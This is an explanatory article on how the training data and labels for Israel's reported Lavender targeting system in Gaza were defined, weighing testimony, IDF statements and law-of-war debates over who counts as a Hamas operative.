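# How the training labels for Israel's Lavender system were reportedly defined and validated

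## What Lavender is and where the evidence about it comes from

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence used in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The public learned of it on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’* that the system drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked people with high ratings as potential targets for assassination. One officer told him that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. The Israeli military says that Lavender is a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and denies that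 it is a list of people to attack.

Press accounts often mention Lavender together with two other systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Where's Daddy? tracks people the military has already marked and alerts officers when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch examined all three systems using public statements, press reports and interviews. It says it confirmed that the military uses a tool with this tracking function, but it confirmed no further technical details.

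### How the scoring reportedly works

Abraham's sources describe a machine-learning system, which is software that derives rules from examples. The examples were people whom Israeli intelligence already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. The sources call these members "operatives", and who counts as one is disputed. The seed list is the list of people already recorded as operatives. The label is the answer attached to each example, in this case whether the person is a known operative.

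The software uses features, which are recorded characteristics such as a person's pattern of phone contacts, to compare the people on the seed list with everyone else. It computes each person's score from their features. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Since officers set the threshold, they also set the length of the list. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the totals "changed all the time" for this reason, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. The figure of 37,000, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population, is therefore the number of people marked at one threshold, whether or not they were attacked. B. said "we took out thousands of people", but Abraham gives no total for how many of those marked the army struck.

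The reported reason for building such a system was a shortage of targets. In earlier wars, an officer who wanted approval to kill someone at home first had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was in. Israeli intelligence calls this process incrimination, and its staff could do it by hand for a few dozen commanders. The sources said that after 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before. Politicians were also asking for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion piece in +972, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu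 asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

Accounts conflict most over what happened between a high score and an attack. The military says that an analyst always had to examine the evidence independently. To be a useful standard, "independently" should mean that the analyst reaches a conclusion from the underlying evidence, without relying on the machine's output, and has the power to contradict it. Abraham's sources say the army did not require this for junior suspects in the first weeks of the war, and B. said he spent 20 seconds checking each name.

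### Six officers, a lecture and a book

Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and, he writes, had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The number of officers behind each claim varies a good deal, and he is fairly open about this.

| Claim in Abraham's investigation | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the early bombing | All six officers |
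| It marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior | Four officers |
| 37,000 was a peak, and the total kept changing | B. alone |
| Almost everyone in Gaza had a score from 1 to 100 | "Sources", number not given |
| A sample check showed 90 per cent accuracy | "Sources", number not given; B. also cites the figure |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One person who worked with the team that trained the system |
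| The check on each name took about 20 seconds | B., about his own practice |

The evidence for the system's existence and rough scale thus comes from several people, but the account of its training data comes from only one, who was at least close to the work. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is good evidence of what B. did but weaker evidence of what other officers did. Other newsrooms could not check these accounts themselves, and Fortune (2024) warned readers of this when it reported the story.

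Two further pieces of evidence, both from before the war, come from commanders in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In February 2023 the head of the unit's data science and AI centre, introduced only as "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham later obtained the footage and the slides. Yoav described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to militants on lists the military already held. The slides show the same steps that the officers described a year later. The tool takes in data about existing Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by how similar they are. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," Yoav said. He also stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the final decisions.

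The lecture is the strongest evidence that the military had built a system of this kind, because the speaker was responsible for the work, spoke before any controversy arose, and described what he considered a success.

*The Human-Machine Team* was published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 told Abraham that the author was the unit's commander, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. Sariel argues that humans are a "bottleneck" in wartime because they cannot produce enough targets per day, and he offers a short guide to building a "target machine". He writes that "hundreds and thousands" of features could raise a person's rating, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a new mobile phone every few months and frequent changes of address. Humans would choose the features at first, and over time the machine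 would find its own. Sariel never mentions Lavender, so although the book is evidence of what he wanted, his examples should not be read as a list of the features Lavender uses. Human Rights Watch also cautions that no one without access to the system can fully know which data points raise a person's score.

It is also uncertain whether Yoav was talking about Lavender. He said that the military first used his tool in the fighting of May 2021, when it helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Abraham writes that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the war that began in October 2023. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the lecture is either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. It is unlikely to be the Gospel. The military also dates that system's first operational use to 2021, but says that it points analysts to physical objects, whereas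 Yoav's tool rated people. The army could have retrained or extended an existing tool for finding squad commanders so that it also found junior members, which would reconcile the two dates, but no source says that this happened. The lecture is therefore good evidence about the method but only indirect evidence about the seed list behind the 37,000 names.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has responded to the claims several times, and its wording has changed. In April 2024 a spokesperson told +972 that the military does not use AI to incriminate people, and that its systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". The IDF went further in its response to the Guardian, which had received the same testimony, saying that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" and that the military has no AI system that identifies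 terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

The IDF (2024) explained its position more fully in a statement published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. The military describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence sources about operatives in Gaza. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that an entry in it cannot be the sole ground for identifying someone as a terrorist who may be targeted. By its account, a trained analyst must make that identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike.

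The military does not say in the current text what the October update changed, but the text differs from the April 2024 response. It no longer includes the flat denial that the military tries to predict who is a terrorist. Instead, the military denies that its tools select targets autonomously. This claim is narrower, and Abraham's sources do not dispute it, since they also describe a human approving each name, however briefly.

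Calling Lavender a "database" does not rule out machine-made scores, since a table of people with such a score in one column is still a database. In its statement, the military says that the Gospel "suggests" objects for analysts to look into, but it neither mentions nor denies suggestions, scores or training for Lavender. The military's older denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because one of its own officers described to an audience in 2023 a tool for finding unknown militants. Both could be true if the military had stopped using that tool by 2024, or if by "identifies" it meant only the analyst's final decision.

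After a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, repeated that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack, UPI (2024) pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. A database of supposed members is therefore in effect a list of potential targets. The military would answer that an entry is only a lead until an analyst has confirmed it, which holds if analysts did confirm each entry. On this point, the military mostly cites its procedures and what they permit, while the officers describe what they did in October and November 2023. Both accounts could be accurate, since the procedures could have required an independent examination that nobody carried out.

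### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a Guardian-produced documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It consists of interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence. According to *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, a critical article in The Times of Israel, at least one interviewee describes Lavender and says it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, with a margin of error of 15 per cent. These figures were not in the 2024 article. The number of phones need not contradict the 37,000, because one person can have several phones. The newspaper also inferred from one interviewee's answers that this person had helped to develop the system. If so, the interviewee was better placed than most of the 2024 witnesses to know how the software worked.

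However, the film is not a fully independent check on the earlier article. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimonies in their investigative reports, so where the film and the article agree, both may be relying on the same person. The Times of Israel reports that the film rarely indicates what job a speaker held, and that some English subtitles contain words the speaker did not say.

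The military's objections changed over the following weeks. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that on 11 September the military said no one could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served. On 1 October, after a representative had seen the whole film, the military issued a ten-page response. In it, the military argued that many of the soldiers were describing only "limited, initial stages" of targeting, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) quotes the military as saying that Lavender is "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and not a database of targets approved for a strike.

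The objection about early stages somewhat weakens claims about how commanders approved strikes. It weakens claims about Lavender much less, because deciding who is a militant happens at the early, intelligence stage, and the people who worked at that stage would know about it. The Guardian rejected the description and said that some interviewees had taken part in final authorisation.

A New York Times investigation from December 2024 gives Abraham's sources some support on a related subject, the number of civilians the military was willing to endanger in a strike. A hostile guest column in TheWrap, *‘NAZA’ Claims About IDF Action in Gaza Deserve a Closer Look*, presents the investigation as the better model because its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records. According to the column, the Times found that on 7 October the military raised the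 limit to as many as 20 civilians per planned strike. Two of Abraham's officers had said the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior operative. This agreement makes the officers more credible in general, but it is not evidence for or against what anyone said about labels or scores.

More witnesses are unlikely to come forward by name soon, because Netanyahu has ordered the attorney general and the Shin Bet security service to identify the film's interviewees and prosecute them, according to The Irish Times' *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026). No court, official inquiry or outside researcher has publicly reported examining the model, its training data or its test results. The Guardian says that its checks on the testimony drew on more than 100 sources and on leaked classified documents. In its statement, published by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the Guardian did not say whether any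 of those documents concern how the army trained or tested Lavender.

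## Where the list of known operatives came from

The military has not published the seed list or explained how it compiled the names. The best clues to the list's origin are how Israeli intelligence identified militants before the war and a few remarks by officers and the military about what goes into their software.

### Incrimination before October 2023

Before the war, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a small group of people. Abraham's sources said it meant a senior military operative whom the rules of the military's International Law Department allowed the army to kill in his private home even if civilians were around. They called this an "especially brutal" way to kill someone, because the strike often killed his whole family. The army therefore chose such targets very carefully and bombed only senior commanders at home, to keep the strikes proportionate under international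 law.

Incriminating one of these few dozen commanders meant cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member of the military wing, finding his home and contact details, and establishing in real time when he was at home. Only the cross-checking determines whether someone is a militant, so that step could supply a label for a machine-learning system. The contact details may matter too. According to The Times of Israel, an interviewee in *NAZA* said that Lavender identifies Hamas members by their cellphone behaviour. Such a model can learn from a known commander only if someone has correctly tied a phone to him. If he had given the phone to his brother, the model would learn the brother's habits as those of a commander.

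Abraham's sources do not say how much evidence an officer needed before calling someone a senior member. The IDF said in its 2024 statement that, under its standard operating procedure, a person can be a target if an analyst identifies him as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or if he takes a direct part in hostilities. The military revises this procedure from time to time, so the pre-war version may have differed. If the definition was the same, foot soldiers already qualified as targets, since it does not depend on rank. But officers had little reason to compile a file on each of them while the army was not bombing foot soldiers at home.

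Finding targets by hand was also slow. Yoav said in his 2023 lecture that new digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten days of fighting in May 2021. Producing that many had sometimes taken "almost a year", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), an article on greatreporter.com, gives a lower starting point of 50 targets a year in Gaza, citing the former military chief Aviv Kochavi. Kochavi's figures come from an account of the Gospel, which marks buildings, so they don't count people. At either rate, officers working by hand could not have supplied the tens of thousands of names the army wanted in October 2023.

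### The evidence that analysts supplied the labels

Three statements, one each from Abraham's sources, Yoav and the military, suggest that people got onto the seed list through analysts' work, but each is also consistent with other explanations.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was trained on information about "known" operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Someone must have identified these people first, which before the war was normally an analyst's job. But "known" could describe a commander whom officers had investigated for years or a man whose name appeared once in a captured document.

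One version of Yoav's remarks is more specific. In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he describes a tool that finds dangerous people using "a list of previously incriminated people". Taken literally, "incriminated" would mean that someone had already established that everyone on the list was a militant who could be targeted. But Ynet, an Israeli news site, did not use the word in its report of the same lecture, and other outlets worded the remark differently again.

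| Outlet | What went into the tool | How long the work used to take |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Defense | "a list of previously incriminated people" | Weeks, with hundreds of investigators |
| Ynet | "a pool of people fed to the system" | Hundreds of hours |
| The Jerusalem Post | "original subgroups" | At times almost a year, apparently for 200 targets |
| Abraham | "existing lists of known militants" | Not given |

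The differences may come from translation or reporters' shorthand, but one of them changes the meaning. Ynet quotes Yoav as saying that the tool picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". In that version, the tool sorted people whom the military already regarded as militants rather than finding unknown ones. The lecture slides suggest that it did look for unknown militants, because they show it rating people who were not on the list. Even if Yoav did say "incriminated", he was describing a tool from 2021 that may not be Lavender.

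The military's sentence is the vaguest of the three. The IDF says that its tools are based on existing intelligence sources that analysts have "gathered, assessed, and categorized". This is a claim about sources, and an analyst can grade an intercepted phone call as reliable without deciding whether either speaker belongs to Hamas. The sentence also covers the Gospel, and the military does not say in the statement that Lavender learned from examples. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that analysts made the labels.

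What is known of Unit 8200's general practice provides some further support. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, by three Israeli officers, G., G. and L., describes how the unit's Data Analytics Center reorganised itself into "human-machine teams". An Italian article, tecnoandroid.it's *NAZA, il documentario sull’IA militare israeliana usata a Gaza*, summarises a 2021 military paper on this change, probably the same one. According to the article, analysts give the software examples of entities they already know, and the software scores others by their similarity to these. The summary is second-hand and an "entity" need not be a person, but in this arrangement analysts choose the examples.

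Outside researchers sometimes describe the training data with more certainty than the evidence supports. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told the German site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender works from "a few actually confirmed cases of militants". Abraham's sources did not say that the examples were few or that all of them had been confirmed, and one source said that the training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

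Analysts' earlier work therefore probably formed at least the core of the seed list. The evidence does not show that every person on the list had been through incrimination.

### What nobody has said about the list

No published account reports who compiled the list used to train Lavender, how many people were on it, how old its entries were, or whether a second analyst reviewed them. The witness who worked with the team that trained the system spoke to Abraham about the loose use of the word "operative", but Abraham does not report him as saying where the rest of the names came from. The 2026 film does not provide these details either. *The Clarion Call of “NAZA”*, a review in The Nation, notes that the film's interviewees include data scientists but finds "little new information" in what they say.

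The list of known operatives probably went well beyond the few dozen commanders who were targets before the war, since they would be a very small base for a model that weighs hundreds of features, as Sariel's book recommends. Abraham's sources said that in the first two weeks of the war officers entered "several thousand" people into home-tracking programs such as Where's Daddy?. These included all members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, all of Hamas's anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's output only about two weeks into the war, so it seems to have had thousands of names from elsewhere, although Lavender was already in use as an auxiliary aid and may have supplied some of them.

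If the developers trained Lavender on records like these, they had thousands of examples. But officers who could incriminate a few dozen commanders by hand are unlikely to have examined thousands of fighters as carefully. A longer list would have given the model more training examples but lowered the average quality of the labels.

An entry several years old could describe a man who has since left an armed group, or a phone number that now belongs to someone else. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a former Hamas member counts as an operative, and said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. The military says it regularly updates the Lavender database and verifies the data, which would reduce this problem if the training examples came from the same records.

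A second reviewer could have caught some of these mistakes before the model learned from them. The military's procedure requires an authorised intelligence officer to approve each target an analyst identifies. But a person can be used as a training example without being proposed for attack, and the military has not said whether anyone had to approve the examples.

### Commanders on the list, foot soldiers in the search

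B. explained to Abraham why the army wanted the system: "We didn't know who the junior operatives were." This also made the system harder to train, because the army had the fewest examples of the people it most wanted to find. If officers really did have the names of all the Nukhba and anti-tank operatives, B.'s remark cannot be true of every low-ranking fighter. He may have meant the ordinary infantry, who were far more numerous than those specialised units.

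If most of the examples were commanders, the model would give high scores to people who live like them. A commander might speak to many subordinates, replace his phone often and move between addresses to avoid attack. The model would tend to miss a young fighter who works in a shop, mostly calls his family and hears from his squad leader twice a month, because he may look just like his neighbours. It might give a higher score to an aid coordinator who has hundreds of contacts and three phones for civilian reasons.

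Israeli intelligence may also have already investigated the people on the list, whatever their rank. Analysts would have found more of their phones, identified more of their contacts and recorded more of their movements than for people they had never investigated. If the features reflected this extra detail, a high score would partly measure how closely Israel had already been watching a person and the people around him.

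Yoav's description of the 2021 tool makes this more plausible. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the unit takes the original subgroups and then calculates their "close circle" of personal connections. The cousin of a closely watched commander would turn up in that circle, while a fighter whose commander was unknown to Israel might not. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives by mistake. These errors fit the explanation but don't prove it, because relatives also talk to militants for ordinary family reasons.

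For the same reason, the tool's reported success in May 2021 is weak evidence that Lavender could find junior members. The Jerusalem Post reports that Yoav's unit successfully targeted at least two Hamas commanders, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit. In that case, the army was looking for people much like those it already knew. The reports of the lecture don't specify how many of the 200 new targets were low-ranking or how many were mistakes.

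The army could have narrowed the gap by adding junior fighters to the training examples once the war had begun. The men who crossed into Israel on 7 October would have been obvious candidates, and the military says it also uses enemy documents to identify targets. No source reports that the developers used either to train Lavender.

### How far the labels were independent human judgement

The labels for commanders whom officers incriminated by hand probably record independent human judgement. The officers worked from the underlying evidence, had no machine-made score to defer to, and had few enough names to take their time. They could still have been wrong, since only Israeli intelligence tested their conclusions and the people they incriminated had no chance to answer.

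The origin of the label is less clear for people added to the list after Unit 8200 began using AI to find targets. If analysts recorded the 200 new targets of May 2021 as incriminated, and Lavender's developers later drew on the same records, some of Lavender's training examples would be people whom an earlier model had picked out. This is an inference, and no source says it happened. It would have been natural, though, because Yoav's tool took a list of incriminated people as its input, and he said the unit used officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

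The effect would depend on what the analysts did with the tool's suggestions in 2021. If they examined the evidence on each person themselves and rejected some of the names, the labels would still record their own judgement. But the earlier model's scores would still have determined whom they looked at, so a fighter with a low score would have had little chance of joining the list. If the analysts mostly accepted the suggestions, the labels would largely repeat the tool's output, and Lavender would have learned the earlier model's mistakes as though they were confirmed cases. The analysts found 200 targets in ten days, or 20 a day, when the same number had previously taken almost a year, but Yoav did not say how many analysts shared the work.

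The size of the list also matters, because 200 machine-suggested names would make up 40 per cent of a list of 500 people but only 4 per cent of a list of 5,000.

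## How the category "Hamas operative" was widened

The quality of the seed list also depends on what its compilers meant by "operative". Abraham's sources describe the army broadening the term both in the examples used to train Lavender and in whom the finished system marked, and commentators often confuse the two. A man who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble. B., the senior officer who used the finished system, said the army sometimes used a broader definition of an operative, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence staff.

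Neither change would have mattered as much if the army had gone on bombing only senior commanders at home.

### Every rank becomes a target

Israel could already lawfully attack a rifleman from Hamas's military wing on a battlefield. After 7 October, the army extended the term "human target" to every rank, and would then also bomb his house to kill him. One of Abraham's sources was surprised to receive orders to bomb the house of "a ground soldier" of so little importance, and called these people "garbage targets". Another officer, A., regarded killing any Hamas soldier as "clearly permitted and legitimate", but objected to the number of civilians the army was willing to kill along with him.

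The policy formally left the line between fighter and civilian where it was, but far more now depended on that line. A brigade commander clearly belongs to the military wing, but a list of tens of thousands of junior men is likely to include part-timers, hangers-on and people who left years ago. Officers also had a rough idea of how long the list should be before they had found the names to fill it. In a +972 Magazine podcast interview, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalled a source explaining that if the army suspects Hamas has 40,000 militants, each with a home, it will aspire to have 40,000 homes to bomb.

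Some testimony describes a practice that went beyond the stated policy. A. said the army could bomb every person who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two", which would include people who had since left. Another source said Lavender marked some minors, because operatives were normally over 17 but this "was not a condition". Abraham said in the podcast that the junior targets could also include people from Hamas's civilian apparatus, but he did not say how many, or how many of his sources had told him this.

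### Civil defence workers as training examples

Abraham's source said the developers trained Lavender on data collected from employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that he was "bothered" by how loosely they used the term "Hamas operative".

He gave no numbers that Abraham printed. Fifty rescue workers among 5,000 fighters would be a minor flaw, but 1,500 would mean the model was partly detecting government employees. It is also unclear which other employees were included. Gaza's interior ministry has run the police and other security services as well as civil defence, and some of their staff are much harder to classify than a firefighter.

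His account also leaves open how these workers were labelled, but his complaint implies that the developers presented them as examples of operatives. He objected to the way the developers used the word "operative", and he warned that Lavender would pick out people with "a civilian communication profile" as a result. A model of this kind usually takes in data about people whose status nobody has established, so the workers could have been in the training data without being labelled as operatives, but then his warning would not follow. He also called their inclusion a "decision", which suggests that somebody chose to include them and that they were not just a few bad entries in an old list. Abraham does not report who made the decision or why.

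All of this rests on one man's testimony. Abraham said in the podcast that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources, and often more for a big claim. Other people may have confirmed this claim without him mentioning them. Or he may have made an exception because this man was unusually close to the work, and warned readers by attributing the claim to him alone.

Other sources offer a little support. They told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers by mistake, because their communication patterns resembled those of known militants. A model trained on civil defence workers would do this, but a model trained only on fighters might too, since rescue crews in wartime talk to local officials, move around at all hours and go to bombed sites.

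These sources called such results mistakes, but if the man who knew the training team is right, the developers had labeled the same kind of people as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data. Two people could therefore count different numbers of errors in the same list of names.

### B.'s movable bar

B. said the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times, he said, the army defined an operative more broadly, and Lavender then began to bring up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

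Setting the bar could mean choosing the score threshold or defining who counts as an operative. Abraham introduces the remark as an explanation of the threshold. When officers lower the threshold, they accept weaker resemblances to the people on the seed list, and police officers may be flagged because they are the next closest match, even if the definition of an operative stays the same. But B. did speak of a definition, which suggests that for a time the army counted an officer in the Hamas-run police as an operative. The developers could have applied that definition by adding police officers to the seed list and retraining the model, or the officers using Lavender could have stopped removing police from its output. B. did not say which of these happened, and any of them could have put more police on the list.

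The difference matters for judging the army, because an army that redefines "operative" stops regarding some misidentifications as mistakes, rather than just tolerating more of them as it would by lowering a threshold.

B. and the man who knew the training team may have been describing the same event. If the developers retrained Lavender during the war on examples that included civil defence workers, B. would have seen more such people on his lists. Or a few civil defence workers may have been among the examples from the start, so that their colleagues received middling scores and appeared only when officers lowered the threshold. Abraham gives no date for either change, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

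Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher in law at Leiden University, does not discuss these possibilities in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a post for the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. She writes that the army lowered the threshold and that police and civil defence workers were in practice "identified as Hamas members". That is a fair reading of B.'s words, but it takes "defined" literally.

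B. did not say that the army killed the police officers it found in this way. He said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on people who help the Hamas government but "don't really endanger soldiers". He was objecting to the inefficiency, although his objection is close to the legal reason for not attacking them.

### Who counts as a member under the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Members of an organised armed group have no such protection. An army may attack them because of their membership, even when they are asleep or eating lunch. No treaty explains how to identify the members of a group that does not publish a list of its soldiers.

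In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, published guidance on who counts as a member of an armed group. Under this guidance, a person is a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters have such a role, and so do commanders who plan and direct attacks. The guidance treats recruiters, fundraisers and cooks as civilians even if they work for the group full time, and an enemy may attack them only while they take part in specific acts of fighting.

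The United States does not accept this test, and several military lawyers and scholars, among them Kenneth Watkin and Michael Schmitt, have argued that it is too narrow. They mainly object that it treats the two sides unequally. Hamas may lawfully attack an Israeli army cook, because he is a soldier, but on the ICRC's test Israel may not attack the cook of a Hamas brigade. These critics would count more of the people who serve in the armed group as members, and some would count all of them. The ICRC answers that state armies enlist people formally and put them in uniform, while irregular groups often do neither, so an attacker who relies on looser signs of membership will kill civilians by mistake.

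Israel's procedure is closer to the critics' view. The IDF's definition covers members of an organised armed group as well as anyone who directly participates in hostilities. It does not require a combat function, so on its wording the brigade's cook is a lawful target, but it does require membership of the armed group. A firefighter employed by a Hamas-run ministry does not meet that requirement, because the ministry is part of the government and not the military wing. The argument over the ICRC's test therefore matters a great deal for cooks and drivers but hardly affects the civil defence workers in Lavender's training data.

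| Person | ICRC's test | Broadest membership test |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter in the military wing | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Full-time cook for a brigade | Civilian | Lawful target |
| Civil defence worker with no role in the wing | Civilian | Civilian |
| Police officer with no role in the wing | Civilian | Civilian, unless the whole force belongs to the armed group |
| Police officer who also fights for a brigade | Lawful target | Lawful target |
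| Former fighter who has left for good | Civilian | Civilian |

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires armies to respect and protect civilian civil defence personnel while they do their work. They can lose this special protection if they go beyond their proper tasks and commit acts harmful to the enemy, but not for taking instructions from military authorities or carrying a light weapon for self-defence. Israel has not joined this treaty, but it is still bound by the customary rule against attacking civilians, which covers a rescue worker whether or not the special protection applies.

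Police are a more difficult case. Israel opened its 2008–09 war in Gaza with strikes that killed many police officers, and argued afterwards that the Hamas-run police were in effect part of Hamas's military forces. A United Nations fact-finding mission led by Richard Goldstone accepted that many officers had come from Hamas or from armed groups, but concluded that the force was a civilian law-enforcement agency. A police officer on the seed list is correctly labelled under Israel's view, but under the mission's view only if the officer also serves in an armed group, which requires evidence beyond the police payroll.

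The 1977 treaty also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one. It does not say how much doubt is enough, and Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses this rule by creating presumptions that people are military objectives. The objection is strong if a high score is enough to make someone a target, but weaker if a high score only leads an analyst to examine the evidence, since the analyst can still presume that the person is a civilian.

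A simple training label also doesn't record how sure the analyst was. If an analyst were 60 per cent sure that one man was an operative and 99 per cent sure about another, both would get the same label, and the model would treat them alike. The developers could have left out the uncertain cases or given them less weight, but nobody has said whether they did.

### Unpaid helpers and former members

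One of Abraham's sources, who criticized Lavender's inaccuracy, called the limits of Hamas affiliation "a vague boundary". One example the source gave was a person who draws no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things".

A man's status depends on the help he gives, not on whether he is paid, since an unpaid volunteer can fire rockets and a salaried clerk can issue birth certificates. A man who regularly keeps watch for a rocket squad during its launches takes a direct part in hostilities each time, and he may have a continuous combat function. A man who only lends the squad leader his car for a family wedding is a civilian on any view. Many helpers fall in between, such as a shopkeeper who stores crates for a brigade and suspects what is in them. Their phone records might look much the same, because each would be calling the same squad leader.

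The source's other example was someone who used to be in Hamas and "is no longer there today". The law is fairly clear that a person who has really left an armed group is a civilian again, just as a retired soldier is. But leaving is hard to prove, because Hamas does not publish resignations and a fighter who goes home to his shop between operations has not left. A. said that having worn the uniform within a year or two was enough, which would mean officers did not have to find out who had really left.

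Before a model can learn which features are associated with being an operative, somebody has to decide whether the helper and the former member are operatives. Better phone data would not have answered that question. The source nevertheless went on to call "each of these features" inaccurate, as if the problem lay in what the machine measures.

### Critics and the military's reply

The critics' case does not depend on the ICRC's test. Even if the law allowed Israel to attack every member of the military wing at any time, including the cooks, the seed list should have contained only members of that wing. According to Abraham's source, it also included people outside it. A model trained on such a list would flag people who resemble employees of the Hamas-run government as well as people who resemble fighters, and no legal category combines the two groups. The Lieber Institute post adds that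 when categories are too broad or ambiguous, the outputs will be "systematically flawed". In other words, errors would fall disproportionately on people like those the developers had mislabelled, in this case rescue workers to whom the law gives special protection.

Human Rights Watch suggests that such a broad category might have come from Israeli military law, which allows the authorities in the occupied territories to ban associations as "hostile organizations". In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights groups as terrorist organisations and detained people merely for belonging to such groups or identifying with them. An intelligence service that works within this system may come to treat affiliation as guilt. But Human Rights Watch says only that the outputs would be biased "if similar broad definitions were used" in training.

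Andersin (2025) is similarly cautious in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*. She calls the reports highly limited and difficult to verify, and her legal criticism is conditional on their being correct.

The military replies that these critics have mistaken a research tool for a targeting decision. It says that an entry in the database is not enough to make anyone a target, and that its targeting procedure binds every intelligence officer. This argument is better than it may sound. The law of war regulates attacks and has few rules about what an army writes in its files. Intelligence services routinely keep records on drivers, relatives and officials who are not targets, because those people lead to others who are. The reply also addresses B.'s point about the movable bar, because if the bar only determines whom analysts examine next, moving it affects only their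 workload.

This works only if someone checks whether a person meets the legal definition after the machine has produced a name. Abraham's sources say that in the first weeks of the war the only check on a junior suspect was whether he was a man, which would have left any male civil defence worker on the list. If they are right, nobody would have compared the label with the legal definition at a later stage, and the developers' loose use of "operative" would have determined who counted as a member of the military wing. The military rejects this account of the checks. However, its statement about the database does not contradict the source on the training data, because an army could train a model on civil defence workers and still forbid its officers to rely on the result.

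### How the military has recorded militants since

Later reporting shows that different parts of the Israeli military have used very different standards for calling someone a militant. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the military had marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, equal to 17 per cent of the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then.

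The best-known claim about the database is that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. Ben Reiff, the host of +972 Magazine's podcast, says that the database implies this. The figure comes from subtraction and may be too high, because it counts as a civilian every dead person who was not a named militant in the database, including any fighter whom Israeli intelligence had never identified or did not know to be dead. It may also be too low, because the ministry's count leaves out many bodies still under the rubble. In addition, if the military used "operative" as loosely in this database as Lavender's developers reportedly did, some of the 8,900 were civilians. The military told the Guardian that the figures in the article were incorrect, but did not say which ones.

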